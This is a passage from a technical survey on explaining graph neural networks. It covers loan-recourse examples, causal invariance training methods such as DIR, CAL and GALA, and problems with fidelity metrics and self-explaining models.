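Lucic and colleagues caution that counterfactuals do not guarantee recourse, meaning a change that the person can make to get a better outcome. For example, $v$ would have the loan without the link to $b$, but $v$ cannot remove the link if $b$ is $v$'s brother, and nobody can remove it if it records a past transaction.

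Some methods for tabular data already let users rule out changes that a person cannot make. *ElliCE* (2026) lets the user fix features such as age, or limit the direction of change so that a person's level of education can rise but not fall. Graph methods can do the same by fixing the weight of a family tie at 1. Counting edits is not enough to measure how hard a change is, because ending a business relationship and finding a new reliable partner each count as one edit, but one may be much harder than the other.

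*Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) avoids telling people to make or break particular relationships. When an edge edit would substantially change a person's neighbourhood, the method turns it into a condition on the whole neighbourhood, such as a minimum average for some feature among the person's peers. For $v$, the contacts' average repayment record would have to reach 1/2. This is the lender's actual rule, and it explains more than an instruction to drop $b$. It also shows that $v$ could get the loan if $b$ or $c$ improved their repayment record instead.

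Advice also has to remain valid after the applicant acts on it. Deleting $b$ brings the score to exactly 1/2, so one new contact with a bad record would return it to 1/3 and $v$ would be refused again. The lender might also retrain the model in the meantime. In a graph, one person's edit also changes other people's inputs. If $v$ has a good repayment record, breaking the link lowers $b$'s score.

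For these reasons, a lender should keep the explanation separate from the advice. The explanation should name both $b$ and $c$, even if one of them is $v$'s brother, because both lowered the score. An explainer that considers only feasible changes would leave the brother out and so hide part of the reason for the refusal. The advice should include only changes that $v$ can make and that would raise the score above the threshold with some margin. If there are no such changes, the lender can still explain the refusal but has no honest advice to offer.

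## Real causes, shortcuts and robust models

The records of $b$ and $c$ lowered $v$'s score, but knowing $b$ and $c$ may have no effect on whether $v$ repays. Income may determine repayment, and people with low incomes may tend to know one another. "Causal" can therefore refer to what made the model give a prediction or to what makes the label true. Gem and its successors look for the first kind of cause by changing the model's input. Other research looks for the second kind, mostly by training models to rely only on the parts of a graph that determine the label.

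### Causes in the model and causes in the data

*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) describes a study of models that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk because the hospitals in the training data had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used such a model to decide who could wait for care would have endangered them.

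For one of these patients, a faithful explanation would list asthma as a reason for the low score. A doctor would find that absurd and so discover the problem. An explainer that left out asthma and listed only medically sensible factors would look more convincing but hide the fault. Asthma is a shortcut here because it is associated with good outcomes in the training data without causing them. A faithful explanation should show any shortcut the model relies on.

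Mesinovic and colleagues use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning to describe what a model can learn. Association concerns which things occur together, intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted, and counterfactual reasoning concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A GNN trained on past records learns associations between graphs and labels. Deleting an edge and rerunning the GNN is an intervention on the GNN, not on the system the graph represents. Estimating a treatment's effects from associations in patient data requires further causal assumptions, however large the dataset.

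Mesinovic and colleagues also warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal terms without the evidence to support them. They propose distinguishing architectures inspired by causal ideas from discoveries validated as causal. By that standard, the training methods below belong to the first group, since their developers mainly tested their accuracy on data that differ from the training set.

### The causal subgraph, the shortcut and the environment

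Most of this work starts from the same structural causal model, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, set out for classifying whole graphs. Each graph $G$ consists of a causal subgraph $C$, which determines the true label $Y$, and a spurious subgraph $S$, which is everything else. The environment $E$ stands for the circumstances of data collection, such as the laboratory, the city or the year. In symbols,

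$$Y = f_Y(C), \qquad Y \perp S \mid C.$$

The second statement means that $S$ gives no further information about the label once $C$ is known. But when $C$ is unknown, $S$ can be very informative. Suppose chemists in one laboratory usually attach nitro groups to carbon rings. In their molecules, a ring predicts mutagenicity even if only the nitro group causes it.

Confounding occurs when two things are correlated because they share a cause. If $C$ influences $S$, then $C$ is the common cause of $S$ and $Y$. The correlation runs along the path $S \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$, which statisticians call a backdoor path. The environment can also make the two subgraphs correlated by influencing both.

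A second laboratory may attach its nitro groups to something else. The share of ring-shaped molecules that are mutagenic then changes, while the effect of a nitro group stays the same. In general, for any two environments $e$ and $e'$,

$$P_e(Y \mid C) = P_{e'}(Y \mid C), \qquad \text{but often} \quad P_e(Y \mid S) \neq P_{e'}(Y \mid S).$$

The training methods use this invariance to distinguish $C$ from $S$. The invariance is an assumption, and it is easier to accept for chemistry than for lending, where the link between income and repayment can itself change in a recession.

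Wu and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Spurious-Motif, to test whether a model can avoid relying on a shortcut. Each of its 18,000 graphs joins a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label. In the training graphs, each motif is joined to its usual base with probability $b$, and to each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. In the test graphs, the pairing is random. At $b = 0.9$, a model that uses only the base classifies 90% of the training graphs correctly but only a third of the test graphs.

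### DIR and the swapped background

Wu and colleagues' training method, Discovering Invariant Rationales (DIR), creates artificial environments by giving each graph new backgrounds. The result is a self-explaining GNN. The method works as follows:

1. A GNN scores every edge and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones, for example 40%, as its estimate of $C$. The remaining edges are its estimate of $S$.
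2. The software collects these estimated backgrounds from many graphs and pairs each estimated $C$ with backgrounds from elsewhere. The new combination keeps the label of the graph that supplied $C$.
3. One classifier predicts from the estimated $C$ and another from the background. During training, the background classifier's output adjusts the first prediction, to absorb whatever bias the background carries.
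4. For a new graph, the model uses only the prediction from $C$.

Let $R_s$ be the average loss when every graph has the background $s$, an intervention that Wu and colleagues write as $do(S = s)$. DIR minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}_s[R_s].$$

The first term encourages good predictions on average over the backgrounds, while the second encourages predictions that are equally good whichever background the software inserts. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

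The table gives accuracy on Spurious-Motif in percent. The last column is the share of DIR's five top-ranked edges that belong to the motif.

| Training data | Ordinary training | DIR without the variance term | DIR | Top edges in the motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 42.99 | 45.87 | 47.03 | 0.257 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 39.69 | 43.81 | 45.50 | 0.255 |
| $b = 0.7$ | 38.93 | 42.69 | 43.36 | 0.247 |
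| $b = 0.9$ | 33.61 | 37.12 | 39.87 | 0.192 |

At $b = 0.9$, ordinary training did about as well as predicting from the base alone, and DIR gained six points. But accuracy was also poor on the balanced data, which has no shortcut to learn, and the test set includes graphs with unusually large bases, so some of the failures must have a cause other than the shortcut. DIR's explanations were also weak. At $b = 0.9$, only about one of its top five edges belonged to the motif, although the best competing method did worse, at 0.148.

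On real data, DIR raised accuracy in classifying the sentiment of sentences from 81.44% to 83.29%. In predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV, it achieved an AUC of 77.05, compared with 76.20 for ordinary training.

### CAL and the backdoor adjustment

Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, use a formula from causal statistics, the backdoor adjustment. It removes the influence of a confounder by averaging over the confounder's values:

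$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\, P(s).$$

The ordinary conditional probability $P(Y \mid C)$ uses the weights $P(s \mid C)$ instead, so it gives the most weight to the backgrounds that usually accompany $C$.

A version of their test data illustrates the difference. Each graph contains one of four equally common motifs, attached to either a tree or a random network. Trees carry 90% of the houses but only 10% of each other motif, so they make up 30% of all the graphs. If a model always recognises a house on a tree but recognises a house on a random network only 40% of the time, the ordinary probability that it recognises a house is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94$. The adjusted probability is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. The adjustment reveals the model's dependence on trees, which was hidden because most houses in the training data are on trees.

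Sui and colleagues' method, Causal Attention Learning (CAL), trains a model to do well on the adjusted measure. An attention module gives each node and edge a weight for the causal part, and the shortcut part gets 1 minus that weight. Separate layers then turn each part into a vector. The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first rewards correct predictions from the causal part. The second pushes the predictions from the shortcut part towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that this part carries no information about the label. For the third, CAL adds the causal vector of one graph to the shortcut vector of another graph chosen at random, and rewards the model for still predicting the first graph's label. Adding vectors avoids joining pieces of real graphs, which could produce chemically invalid molecules.

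When 90% of the training houses were on trees, CAL raised a GIN's accuracy on unbiased test graphs from 89.62% to 95.25%. When the training data had no bias, CAL made almost no difference (96.74% and 96.94%). This is what we would expect if CAL works by weakening the shortcut.

The evidence from real graphs is weaker. Sui and colleagues take CAL's gains on ordinary datasets as a sign that shifts between training and test data are common. But they used cross-validation, which draws the training and test sets from the same collection. With a GIN, the gain was smaller than the variation between folds on all six datasets tested this way.

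"Cause" also has different meanings in DIR and CAL. In Wu and colleagues' diagram, $Y$ is the true label, and $C$ confounds the relation between $S$ and $Y$. In Sui and colleagues' diagram, $Y$ is the model's prediction, and $S$ confounds the relation between $C$ and $Y$. In practice the two aims converge, because both methods train against the true labels. Both methods produce a new model that ought to predict for better reasons, rather than explaining an existing model. A separate test is needed to check whether the new model predicts from the subgraph it displays.

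### Later tests of DIR and CAL

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that separates two ways test data can differ from training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the label does not, as when handwritten digits appear in colours missing from the training set. Under concept shift, the relation changes, as when most red digits are sevens in training but twos in the test. On molecules that may inhibit HIV, grouped by size, DIR compared well with other methods under concept shift but failed under covariate shift. Swapping backgrounds seen in training, as DIR does, may teach a model to ignore those backgrounds without preparing it for new ones.

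Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) retested DIR more broadly in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*. DIR scored below ordinary training on 12 of 13 splits. On one split with planted motifs and changed base graphs, it reached 39.99%, compared with 63.8% for ordinary training. Many of the other gaps were small, and Qiu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the results give little reason to choose DIR today.

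Their own method, IDG, does not need to know which environment a graph came from. Trained GNNs tend to produce shorter vectors for unfamiliar inputs, so IDG selects a subgraph that both predicts the label and produces a long vector, on the theory that familiar parts are the stable ones. This works only if environments change $S$ more than $C$ and the causal subgraphs in the test data resemble those in training. IDG did best on most splits and scored 82.53% on the one where DIR scored 39.99%. Removing the vector-length term lowered scores by 1 to 6 points on the four datasets where Qiu and colleagues tried it, so much of the improvement came from the rest of the design.

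IDG also shows that robust accuracy does not prove that a model has found the cause. On another motif split, where graph size changes, it classified 73.23% of the test graphs correctly, but the subgraphs it selected contained only 30% of the motif edges, and only 34% of the selected edges belonged to a motif.

An ordinary GNN may already learn most of what these methods try to teach it. In *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a GIN on motif graphs with a shortcut, and its test accuracy rose slowly from 35.4% to 73.0%. When they froze the model after ten passes through the data and refitted only its last layer, on a sample in which the background no longer predicted the label, accuracy reached 87.5%. The node vectors evidently held the information about the motif early on, but the last layer gave it too little weight.

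Refitting a last layer takes little compute, but preparing the balanced sample requires knowing the shortcut. Yao and colleagues propose SCARCE, which learns graph representations without class labels. A second network is trained to predict each graph's environment from its vector, while the GNN is trained to make that prediction harder and still be able to reconstruct the graph. SCARCE needs the training graphs sorted into environments, either from the dataset's records or by automatic clustering.

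### Whether one environment is enough

A developer often has a single pool of data with no record of where each graph came from. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves that no method can identify $C$ from such data without further assumptions.

Their proof uses graphs with two pieces, $C$ and $S$, and two possible labels. Each piece comes in two versions, one for each label, but sometimes the wrong version appears. Suppose there are two environments:

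| | $C$ matches the label | $S$ matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 80% | 90% |
| Second environment | 80% | 70% |
| Both mixed equally | 80% | 80% |

Anyone who can see the two environments separately can pick out $C$, because its link to the label is stable. In the mixture, both pieces match the label equally often. Swapping the names $C$ and $S$ would leave the data the same, so any algorithm that finds the right piece in one case must fail in the other, no matter how much more data of the same kind it gets.

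Chen and colleagues derive two minimal conditions for success. The first, variation sufficiency, is that for every spurious piece, the training data include at least two environments in which its link to the label differs while the link for $C$ stays the same. If all nitro groups in the data sit on carbon rings, no method can tell whether the nitro group or the ring matters. The second, variation consistency, is that the same piece has the stronger link to the label in every environment, which rules out ties like the one in the mixture. A developer who does not know $C$ cannot check either condition directly.

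The proof also shows how DIR can fail. Suppose $C$ matches the label in 75% of graphs and $S$ in 85%, and the model mistakes $S$ for the causal part. DIR then keeps $S$ with its label and swaps in $C$ from other graphs. $S$ still matches the label 85% of the time, but $C$ now matches only 50% of the time, no better than chance. The intervention has therefore removed the real signal and kept the shortcut. This failure is less likely on Spurious-Motif, where the motif always matches the label and is therefore the better predictor. Real labels, such as laboratory test results, contain errors, so the causal part may not always match them.

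To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced DIR with GREA, a refined method that swaps backgrounds in the same way. They also developed GALA, which first trains an ordinary assistant model and divides the training graphs by whether the assistant labels them correctly. If the assistant has learned the shortcut, the shortcut works on the graphs it labels correctly and fails on the others. GALA then looks for a subgraph that appears in both groups among graphs with the same label. The table gives accuracy in percent on three-class versions of the two-piece graphs.

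| Strength of the link to the label | Ordinary training | GREA | CAL | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ 0.8, $S$ 0.6 | 77.33 | 82.86 | 76.98 | 84.27 |
| $C$ 0.8, $S$ 0.7 | 75.65 | 82.72 | 62.95 | 83.65 |
| $C$ 0.8, $S$ 0.9 | 51.37 | 50.34 | 51.57 | 76.42 |
| $C$ 0.7, $S$ 0.9 | 42.73 | 39.01 | 46.23 | 72.50 |

GREA did better than ordinary training when the causal piece was the better predictor, but slightly worse when the shortcut predicted better in training, which is when a developer most needs help. On eight more realistic datasets, the average score was 65.79 for ordinary training, 62.36 for GREA, 66.07 for CAL and 73.64 for GALA. Most of GALA's lead comes from one dataset of coloured digits, where it scored 68.94 against 21.56 for ordinary training. On the other seven, its average gain was about two points.

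Data from extra environments, where available, can be very useful for identifying causes. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, data from two sufficiently different additional environments are enough to work out which variables cause which, however many variables there are. Finding the causal part of a molecule is a different task, but the result suggests that a lender would learn more from a second city's records than from a larger sample from the first.

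### Repairing a model by correcting its explanations

A person who recognises a shortcut can supply the knowledge that the data lack. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, have an expert correct the model's explanations and then train the model on the corrections. Their method, XIGL, works as follows:

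1. An expert marks which nodes the model should rely on in ten graphs, and the GNN trains on these.
2. The software computes explanations for the remaining training graphs and selects those that seem most useful to correct.
3. The expert marks the relevant nodes in the selected graphs.
4. The GNN trains further on all the marked graphs, and the cycle repeats until the budget for marking runs out.

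The explanations are gradients with respect to each node's features. Let $s_j$ be the gradient for node $j$, and let $e_j$ be 1 if the expert marked the node as relevant and 0 otherwise. Besides the usual classification loss, the model pays a penalty of

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

The penalty is the share of the squared gradients that falls on irrelevant nodes. If a shortcut node has a gradient of 3 and two relevant nodes have gradients of 1 each, the penalty is 9/11, or about 0.82. Because the denominator includes all the gradients, the model can't lower the penalty by shrinking them all by the same factor and has to change their proportions instead.

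XIGL can select graphs at random or select those whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. Younesian and colleagues add two strategies based on the explanations. One selects graphs whose gradients are spread most evenly over the nodes, and the other selects those whose gradients are most concentrated. The second is based on the idea that networks learn simple patterns first, so an explanation heavily concentrated on a few nodes may reflect a shortcut.

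Younesian and colleagues tested XIGL on two datasets. The first consists of random graphs, each labelled according to which of two motifs was planted in it, but the training graphs also contain purple nodes for one label and cyan nodes for the other. The second consists of handwritten digits turned into graphs, with coloured patches that match the digit in training but are random in the test. The budget was 110 marked graphs out of 700 for the first dataset and 510 marked graphs for the second, which they put at less than 20% of the training data.

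The table gives test accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50 on the motifs and about 10 on the digits.

| Data and model | No marking | All graphs marked | Limited budget, random choice | Limited budget, most concentrated explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs, GCN | 60.40 | 71.20 | 58.13 | 64.00 |
| Motifs, GIN | 52.93 | 74.20 | 68.80 | 66.93 |
| Motifs, GraphSAGE | 56.80 | 70.53 | 59.87 | 56.27 |
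| Motifs, GAT | 50.93 | 74.27 | 52.67 | 50.13 |
| Digits, GCN | 26.28 | 30.57 | 26.52 | 28.75 |
| Digits, GIN | 0.20 | 33.38 | 32.74 | 27.77 |
| Digits, GraphSAGE | 31.50 | 30.68 | 25.86 | 28.28 |
| Digits, GAT | 22.61 | 25.25 | 26.90 | 28.57 |

GraphSAGE is another common type of GNN. The GIN's 0.20% on digits is far below guessing and may be a misprint for 20%.

Marking every graph improved accuracy in seven of the eight cases, so corrected explanations can weaken a shortcut, but they fell far short of removing its effect. On the digits, the best model with every graph marked reached 33%, whereas Sui and colleagues' GIN scored above 96% on similar digit graphs without planted colours. On the motifs, accuracy with every graph marked varied by about 20 points between runs.

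There is little evidence that choosing the graphs strategically, rather than at random, saves expert time. Younesian and colleagues consider the strategy based on concentrated explanations the most consistent, but it beat random choice in only four of the eight cases. The columns are also not strictly comparable, because the motif experiments with a limited budget used up to 25 coloured nodes per graph, while those in the first two columns used one.

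No human expert took part either. The software supplied the correct nodes from the design of the datasets, so we know how many graphs needed correcting but not how long an expert would take. Real experts would make mistakes, though Younesian and colleagues point out that they need only recognise an obvious shortcut, not the true mechanism. The method also depends on faithful explanations. If the gradients don't reflect what the model uses, correcting them may leave the shortcut in place. This is a particular risk for shortcuts made of edges, because the penalty covers only the model's response to node features.

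### The Explanation-Generalization Score

If correct explanations make a model more robust, then robustness might serve as a test of explanations. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, build a score on this idea. They first train an ordinary GNN and run an explainer on it. A second GNN then trains with a penalty on the gradients of all nodes that the explainer considered unimportant. For an explainer $X$, the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) compares the two models on shifted test data:

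$$\mathrm{EGS}(X) = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}(\text{guided by } X) - \mathrm{Perf}(\text{ordinary})}{\mathrm{Perf}(\text{ordinary})} \times 100\%.$$

If the ordinary model has an accuracy of 80% and the guided model 84%, the score is 5. A negative score means the explanations made the guided model worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight explainers on two synthetic datasets, with triangles and pentagons as the planted motifs, and two sets of molecules. They divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one part and tested on the others. With four types of GNN and five repetitions, the experiment required 11,200 models.

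The study began with the true explanations, which came from the design of the synthetic graphs and from chemical knowledge. The table summarises the scores for GATs, eight per dataset.

| Dataset | Average EGS | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 5.5 | 3.06 | 10.58 |
| Pentagons | 3.2 | 0.58 | 7.76 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl groups | 1.9 | 0.33 | 5.04 |
| Mutagenicity | 4.8 | 0.01 | 10.35 |

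All 32 scores are positive, but Zhang and colleagues report the highest of three scores for each part of the data, which favours that result. If guidance raised or lowered accuracy at random, independently each time, the highest of three scores would be positive in seven cases out of eight. Getting 32 positive scores would still be unlikely, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. The benefit also depends on the model. With GINs, even the true explanations gave negative scores on two parts of the fluoride and carbonyl data.

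The eight explainers did worse than the true explanations, and the results give no overall ranking of them. On the mutagenicity data divided by molecular weight, most had positive scores, but Input×Gradient had negative scores on two of the four parts. On the triangles, most scored exactly zero, though saliency and PGExplainer were partial exceptions.

Those zeros are weak evidence about the explainers. Before training the second model, the software finds the connected pattern that an explainer selects most often and marks every copy of it in every graph as important. On the triangles, this pattern was often a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so the software marked all nodes as important. This left nothing to penalize, and the guided model was the same as the ordinary one.

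A deeper problem is that EGS measures whether explanations identify the real cause of the label, although they are meant to describe the model. Suppose an ordinary GNN trained on Spurious-Motif relies on the base and classifies 34% of the test graphs correctly. A faithful explainer highlights the base. A second model guided by this explainer will also rely on the base, so the score will be close to zero. Another explainer always highlights the motif, regardless of what the GNN uses. If its guidance raises accuracy to 50%, it scores 47, even though it is wrong about what the GNN uses.

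EGS may still suit a chemist who wants hypotheses about molecules and does not care how the first model reached its predictions. But for a developer or an auditor looking for a shortcut, it can score the wrong explainer higher. EGS does not distinguish between two possible reasons for Input×Gradient's negative scores: it may have picked out irrelevant atoms, or it may have correctly identified atoms that the GNN relied on even though they do not make a molecule mutagenic.

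## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An explainer that always highlights the motif may describe the task correctly and still be wrong about the GNN. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. Suppose the lender tells $v$ that a low income led to the refusal. Most people would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model does not use income.

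Comparing an explanation with a planted motif or a known chemical group measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, since a person decided what the right answer was. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) built two test models whose explanations were plausible but unfaithful. The models classified handwritten digits turned into graphs, in which two coloured corner patches also indicated the digit. The explanations matched the digit and its immediate surroundings almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 99%. But when Azzolin and colleagues gave the patches the colours of a different digit, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for one model and 3.4% for the other. Both models relied heavily on the patches, which their explanations left out.

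Faithful explanations are more likely to be right about the world if the model is very accurate. Zheng and colleagues measure what an explanation misses by how much information the rest of the graph still carries about the label. Suppose an explanation misses nothing about the output of a two-class model with error rate $\epsilon$. They prove that, under certain conditions, what it misses about the true label is then at most

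$$-\epsilon \log_2 \epsilon - (1-\epsilon) \log_2 (1-\epsilon) \text{ bits.}$$

A perfect explanation of a model that is wrong 5% of the time could miss up to 0.29 bits of information about the task, out of a possible 1 bit. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the limit rises to 0.72 bits, so even a perfect explanation may reveal little about the task.

### Why fidelity scores can mislead

Most papers estimate faithfulness with Fid+ and Fid−, which require running the model on a graph with pieces missing. Zheng and colleagues object that such a graph may be unlike any in the training data. In one dataset of mutagenic molecules, the accepted explanation is a nitro group with only two edges. If a model was trained on whole molecules, its accuracy on them does not guarantee a sensible output for two bonds alone. If the output changes, the explanation may have left out important evidence,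 or the fragment may just be too unlike the training data.

*GInX-Eval* found signs of this problem in a trained GIN. The model's internal vectors for fragments of toxic molecules were closer to its vectors for non-toxic molecules than to those for toxic ones, so it classified valid toxic fragments as harmless.

The same paper compared real explainers with three artificial ones. "Truth" returns the known answer, "Random" gives each edge a random weight, and "Inverse" gives high weights to exactly the wrong edges. On a dataset of planted motifs, Random got the best score on a measure like Fid−. On a set of digit graphs, Inverse had the best score by a wide margin. The rankings also changed when the software set the weights of unwanted edges to zero instead of deleting them.

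Some deletion tests are still useful despite these results. A deletion test always shows how the model behaves on the edited graph, and some edited graphs are ordinary. Deleting $b$ from the loan graph leaves an applicant with two contacts, and the lender has probably seen many of those. Deleting all three contacts leaves no numbers to average, so the mean is undefined. If the software returns 0 in that case, refusal becomes certain and the Fid+ of the full set of edges is −1/3. If it returns 1, the Fid+ is 2/3. The score then depends on a default value chosen by a programmer, which has nothing to do with why the model refused $v$.

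*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compares the scores of gradient explanations with a random baseline. This corrects for unfamiliar graphs only if random deletions make a graph about as unfamiliar as the explainer's deletions do. Many papers still rely on the standard scores. In the July 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, EiG-Search clearly beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. That comparison used only Fid+ and Fid−, so unfamiliar graphs could account for some of the gaps.

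### Robust Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues' own repair, Robust Fidelity, removes less. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ pick each edge of a set independently with probability $\alpha$. With $S$ as the explanation and $y$ as the predicted class, the two scores are averages of

$$f(G)_y - f\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)_y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(G)_y - f\big(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)_y$$

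over many random draws. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives back the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9, so each draw removes about a tenth of the explanation or a tenth of everything else.

In the loan example, let $S$ contain the edges to $b$ and $c$. Both edges remain in 81% of draws, one disappears in 18%, and both disappear in 1%. The average probability of refusal is $0.81 \times 2/3 + 0.18 \times 1/2 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.63$, so the robust Fid+ is about 0.037. It is 0.017 for $b$ alone and −0.033 for $a$. The order is the same as with ordinary Fid+, but the differences are much smaller.

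Zheng and colleagues tested the scores by taking explanations known to be correct, deleting some of their edges and adding wrong ones. A good score should fall steadily as an explanation gets further from the correct one, giving a rank correlation of −1 between the score and that distance.

| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 |
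| GCN, houses and rings | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GCN, mutagenic molecules | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN, houses and rings | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| GIN, mutagenic molecules | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The improvement is large, but on one of the eight combinations both scores ranked the explanations in reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN had not learned that task well. If so, the model may not have been using the planted pattern, and a low score for that pattern would be correct. The test cannot show whether the model used the pattern, because it uses the planted pattern as the right answer, which is a criterion for plausibility.

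Robust Fidelity also does not solve the problem of size, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, because the whole graph still gets a perfect score for sufficiency. Very small explanations are also a problem. When an explanation has only two edges, 81% of the draws for the robust Fid+ remove nothing, so the score depends on the remaining 19%.

### Retraining the model on incomplete graphs

*GInX-Eval* makes the incomplete graphs familiar instead. The procedure has four steps:

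1. An explainer ranks the edges of every graph in the training and test sets.
2. The software deletes the top-ranked share $t$ of the edges, for example 10%, from all these graphs.
3. The model trains further on the reduced training graphs.
4. The score is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the reduced test graphs.

A high score means the model could not recover even after retraining on the graphs with edges deleted, so those edges must have carried information it needed. On a dataset of planted houses and grids, deleting edges in the Inverse order lowered accuracy when the model was not retrained, even though those edges were irrelevant. The drop disappeared when the model was retrained.

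*GInX-Eval* concludes that several popular explainers, including integrated gradients and PGExplainer, are no better than random. GNNExplainer did better than the gradient methods. Nerini and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2026, ranking integrated gradients first and finding GNNExplainer close to chance on edges. Unlike *GInX-Eval*, they did not retrain their models, and they tested predictions about nodes and edges rather than whole graphs. Either difference may explain the disagreement.

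There is also reason to discount the verdict of "no better than random", because on all but one of the datasets, random deletions did about as much damage as deleting the known answers. On those datasets, the test can barely distinguish the right answer from a random one, so a tie with random is weak evidence against an explainer.

Retraining also tests a different model from the one being explained, so an explanation that is faithful to the original model can get a low score. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and the original model relied on the first. Deleting that group everywhere and retraining can lead the model to use the second instead, so accuracy hardly falls. *GInX-Eval* acknowledges that correlated edges can hide a loss in this way until all of them are deleted. Because the model has to be retrained for every explainer and every share of deleted edges, the paper recommends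 the procedure for checking other metrics, not for routine use.

A retrained model can also learn to predict the label from which parts of the input are missing, for example if an explainer deletes oxygen atoms from toxic molecules and carbon atoms from harmless ones. *F-Fidelity* (2024) avoids this by training the model further on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed, before applying any explainer. It then removes only a limited part of each input. In tests on deliberately degraded explainers, it recovered the correct ranking better than earlier scores did. If the explainer is already faithful, F-Fidelity's results can also show how large the true explanation is. However, the tests used images, time series and text, so they do not show how well the method works on graphs. Like *GInX-Eval*, it also evaluates a modified copy of the model instead of the one that made the decision.

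### Self-explaining GNNs and GSAT

Self-explaining GNNs seem to make such tests unnecessary. They have two parts, an extractor $e$ that selects a subgraph and a classifier $g$ that predicts from it:

$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

GSAT (short for graph stochastic attention) is a common example. Its extractor reads the whole graph and gives each edge a probability $p$. During training, the software keeps or drops edges at random with these probabilities, and the classifier predicts the label from what remains. The loss combines the classification error with a penalty for each edge, which is

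$$p \ln \frac{p}{r} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

The developer chooses the default probability $r$. If $r$ is 0.5, the penalty is zero for an edge with $p = 0.5$ and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for an edge with $p = 1$. Training therefore pushes the extractor to make an edge certain only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. After training, the edges with high probabilities form the explanation. SMGNN, another self-explaining design, has a simpler penalty proportional to the size of the selected subgraph.

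Giving the classifier only a selected subgraph doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, though it is intended to. The classifier can't use anything outside the subgraph, but the extractor that selects it is also part of the model and receives the whole graph. The extractor could compute the prediction from the whole graph and encode it in the choice of subgraph.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

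Azzolin and colleagues proved that this can be an optimal solution for training. Suppose every graph contains the same few nodes, one for each class, which they call an anchor set. Because these nodes appear in every graph, their presence gives no information about the label. The extractor can still work out the label from the whole graph and return the anchor node for that class, which the classifier then translates back into the label. Under their theorem, this arrangement reaches the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT, SMGNN, CAL and two other designs, provided that the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections. Sui and colleagues designed CAL to find causal subgraphs, yet an extractor can minimize its expected loss by selecting nodes that have no causal effect on the label.

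Their main example is a set of graphs made of red and blue nodes. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no connections and no bearing on the label. The following model is always right:

$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green} & \text{if } \#\text{red} \geq \#\text{blue} \\ \text{violet} & \text{if } \#\text{blue} > \#\text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(\text{green}) = 0, \quad g(\text{violet}) = 1.$$

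For a graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes, a green node and a violet node, the extractor returns the green node and the classifier predicts 0. If somebody adds two blue nodes, the extractor returns the violet node and the prediction becomes 1, even though the green node is unchanged. A user reading the explanations would conclude that green nodes lead to label 0, although only the red and blue nodes matter. An equally accurate model could return the violet node for label 0 and the green node for label 1.

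The penalties do not prevent this and may encourage it. A single node is the smallest explanation the model can return, so it incurs the smallest penalty, and the predictions are perfect. Zheng and colleagues' proof also assumes that any graph containing a given explanation has that same explanation. That assumption fails here because every graph contains the green node, but the model explains some of them with the violet one.

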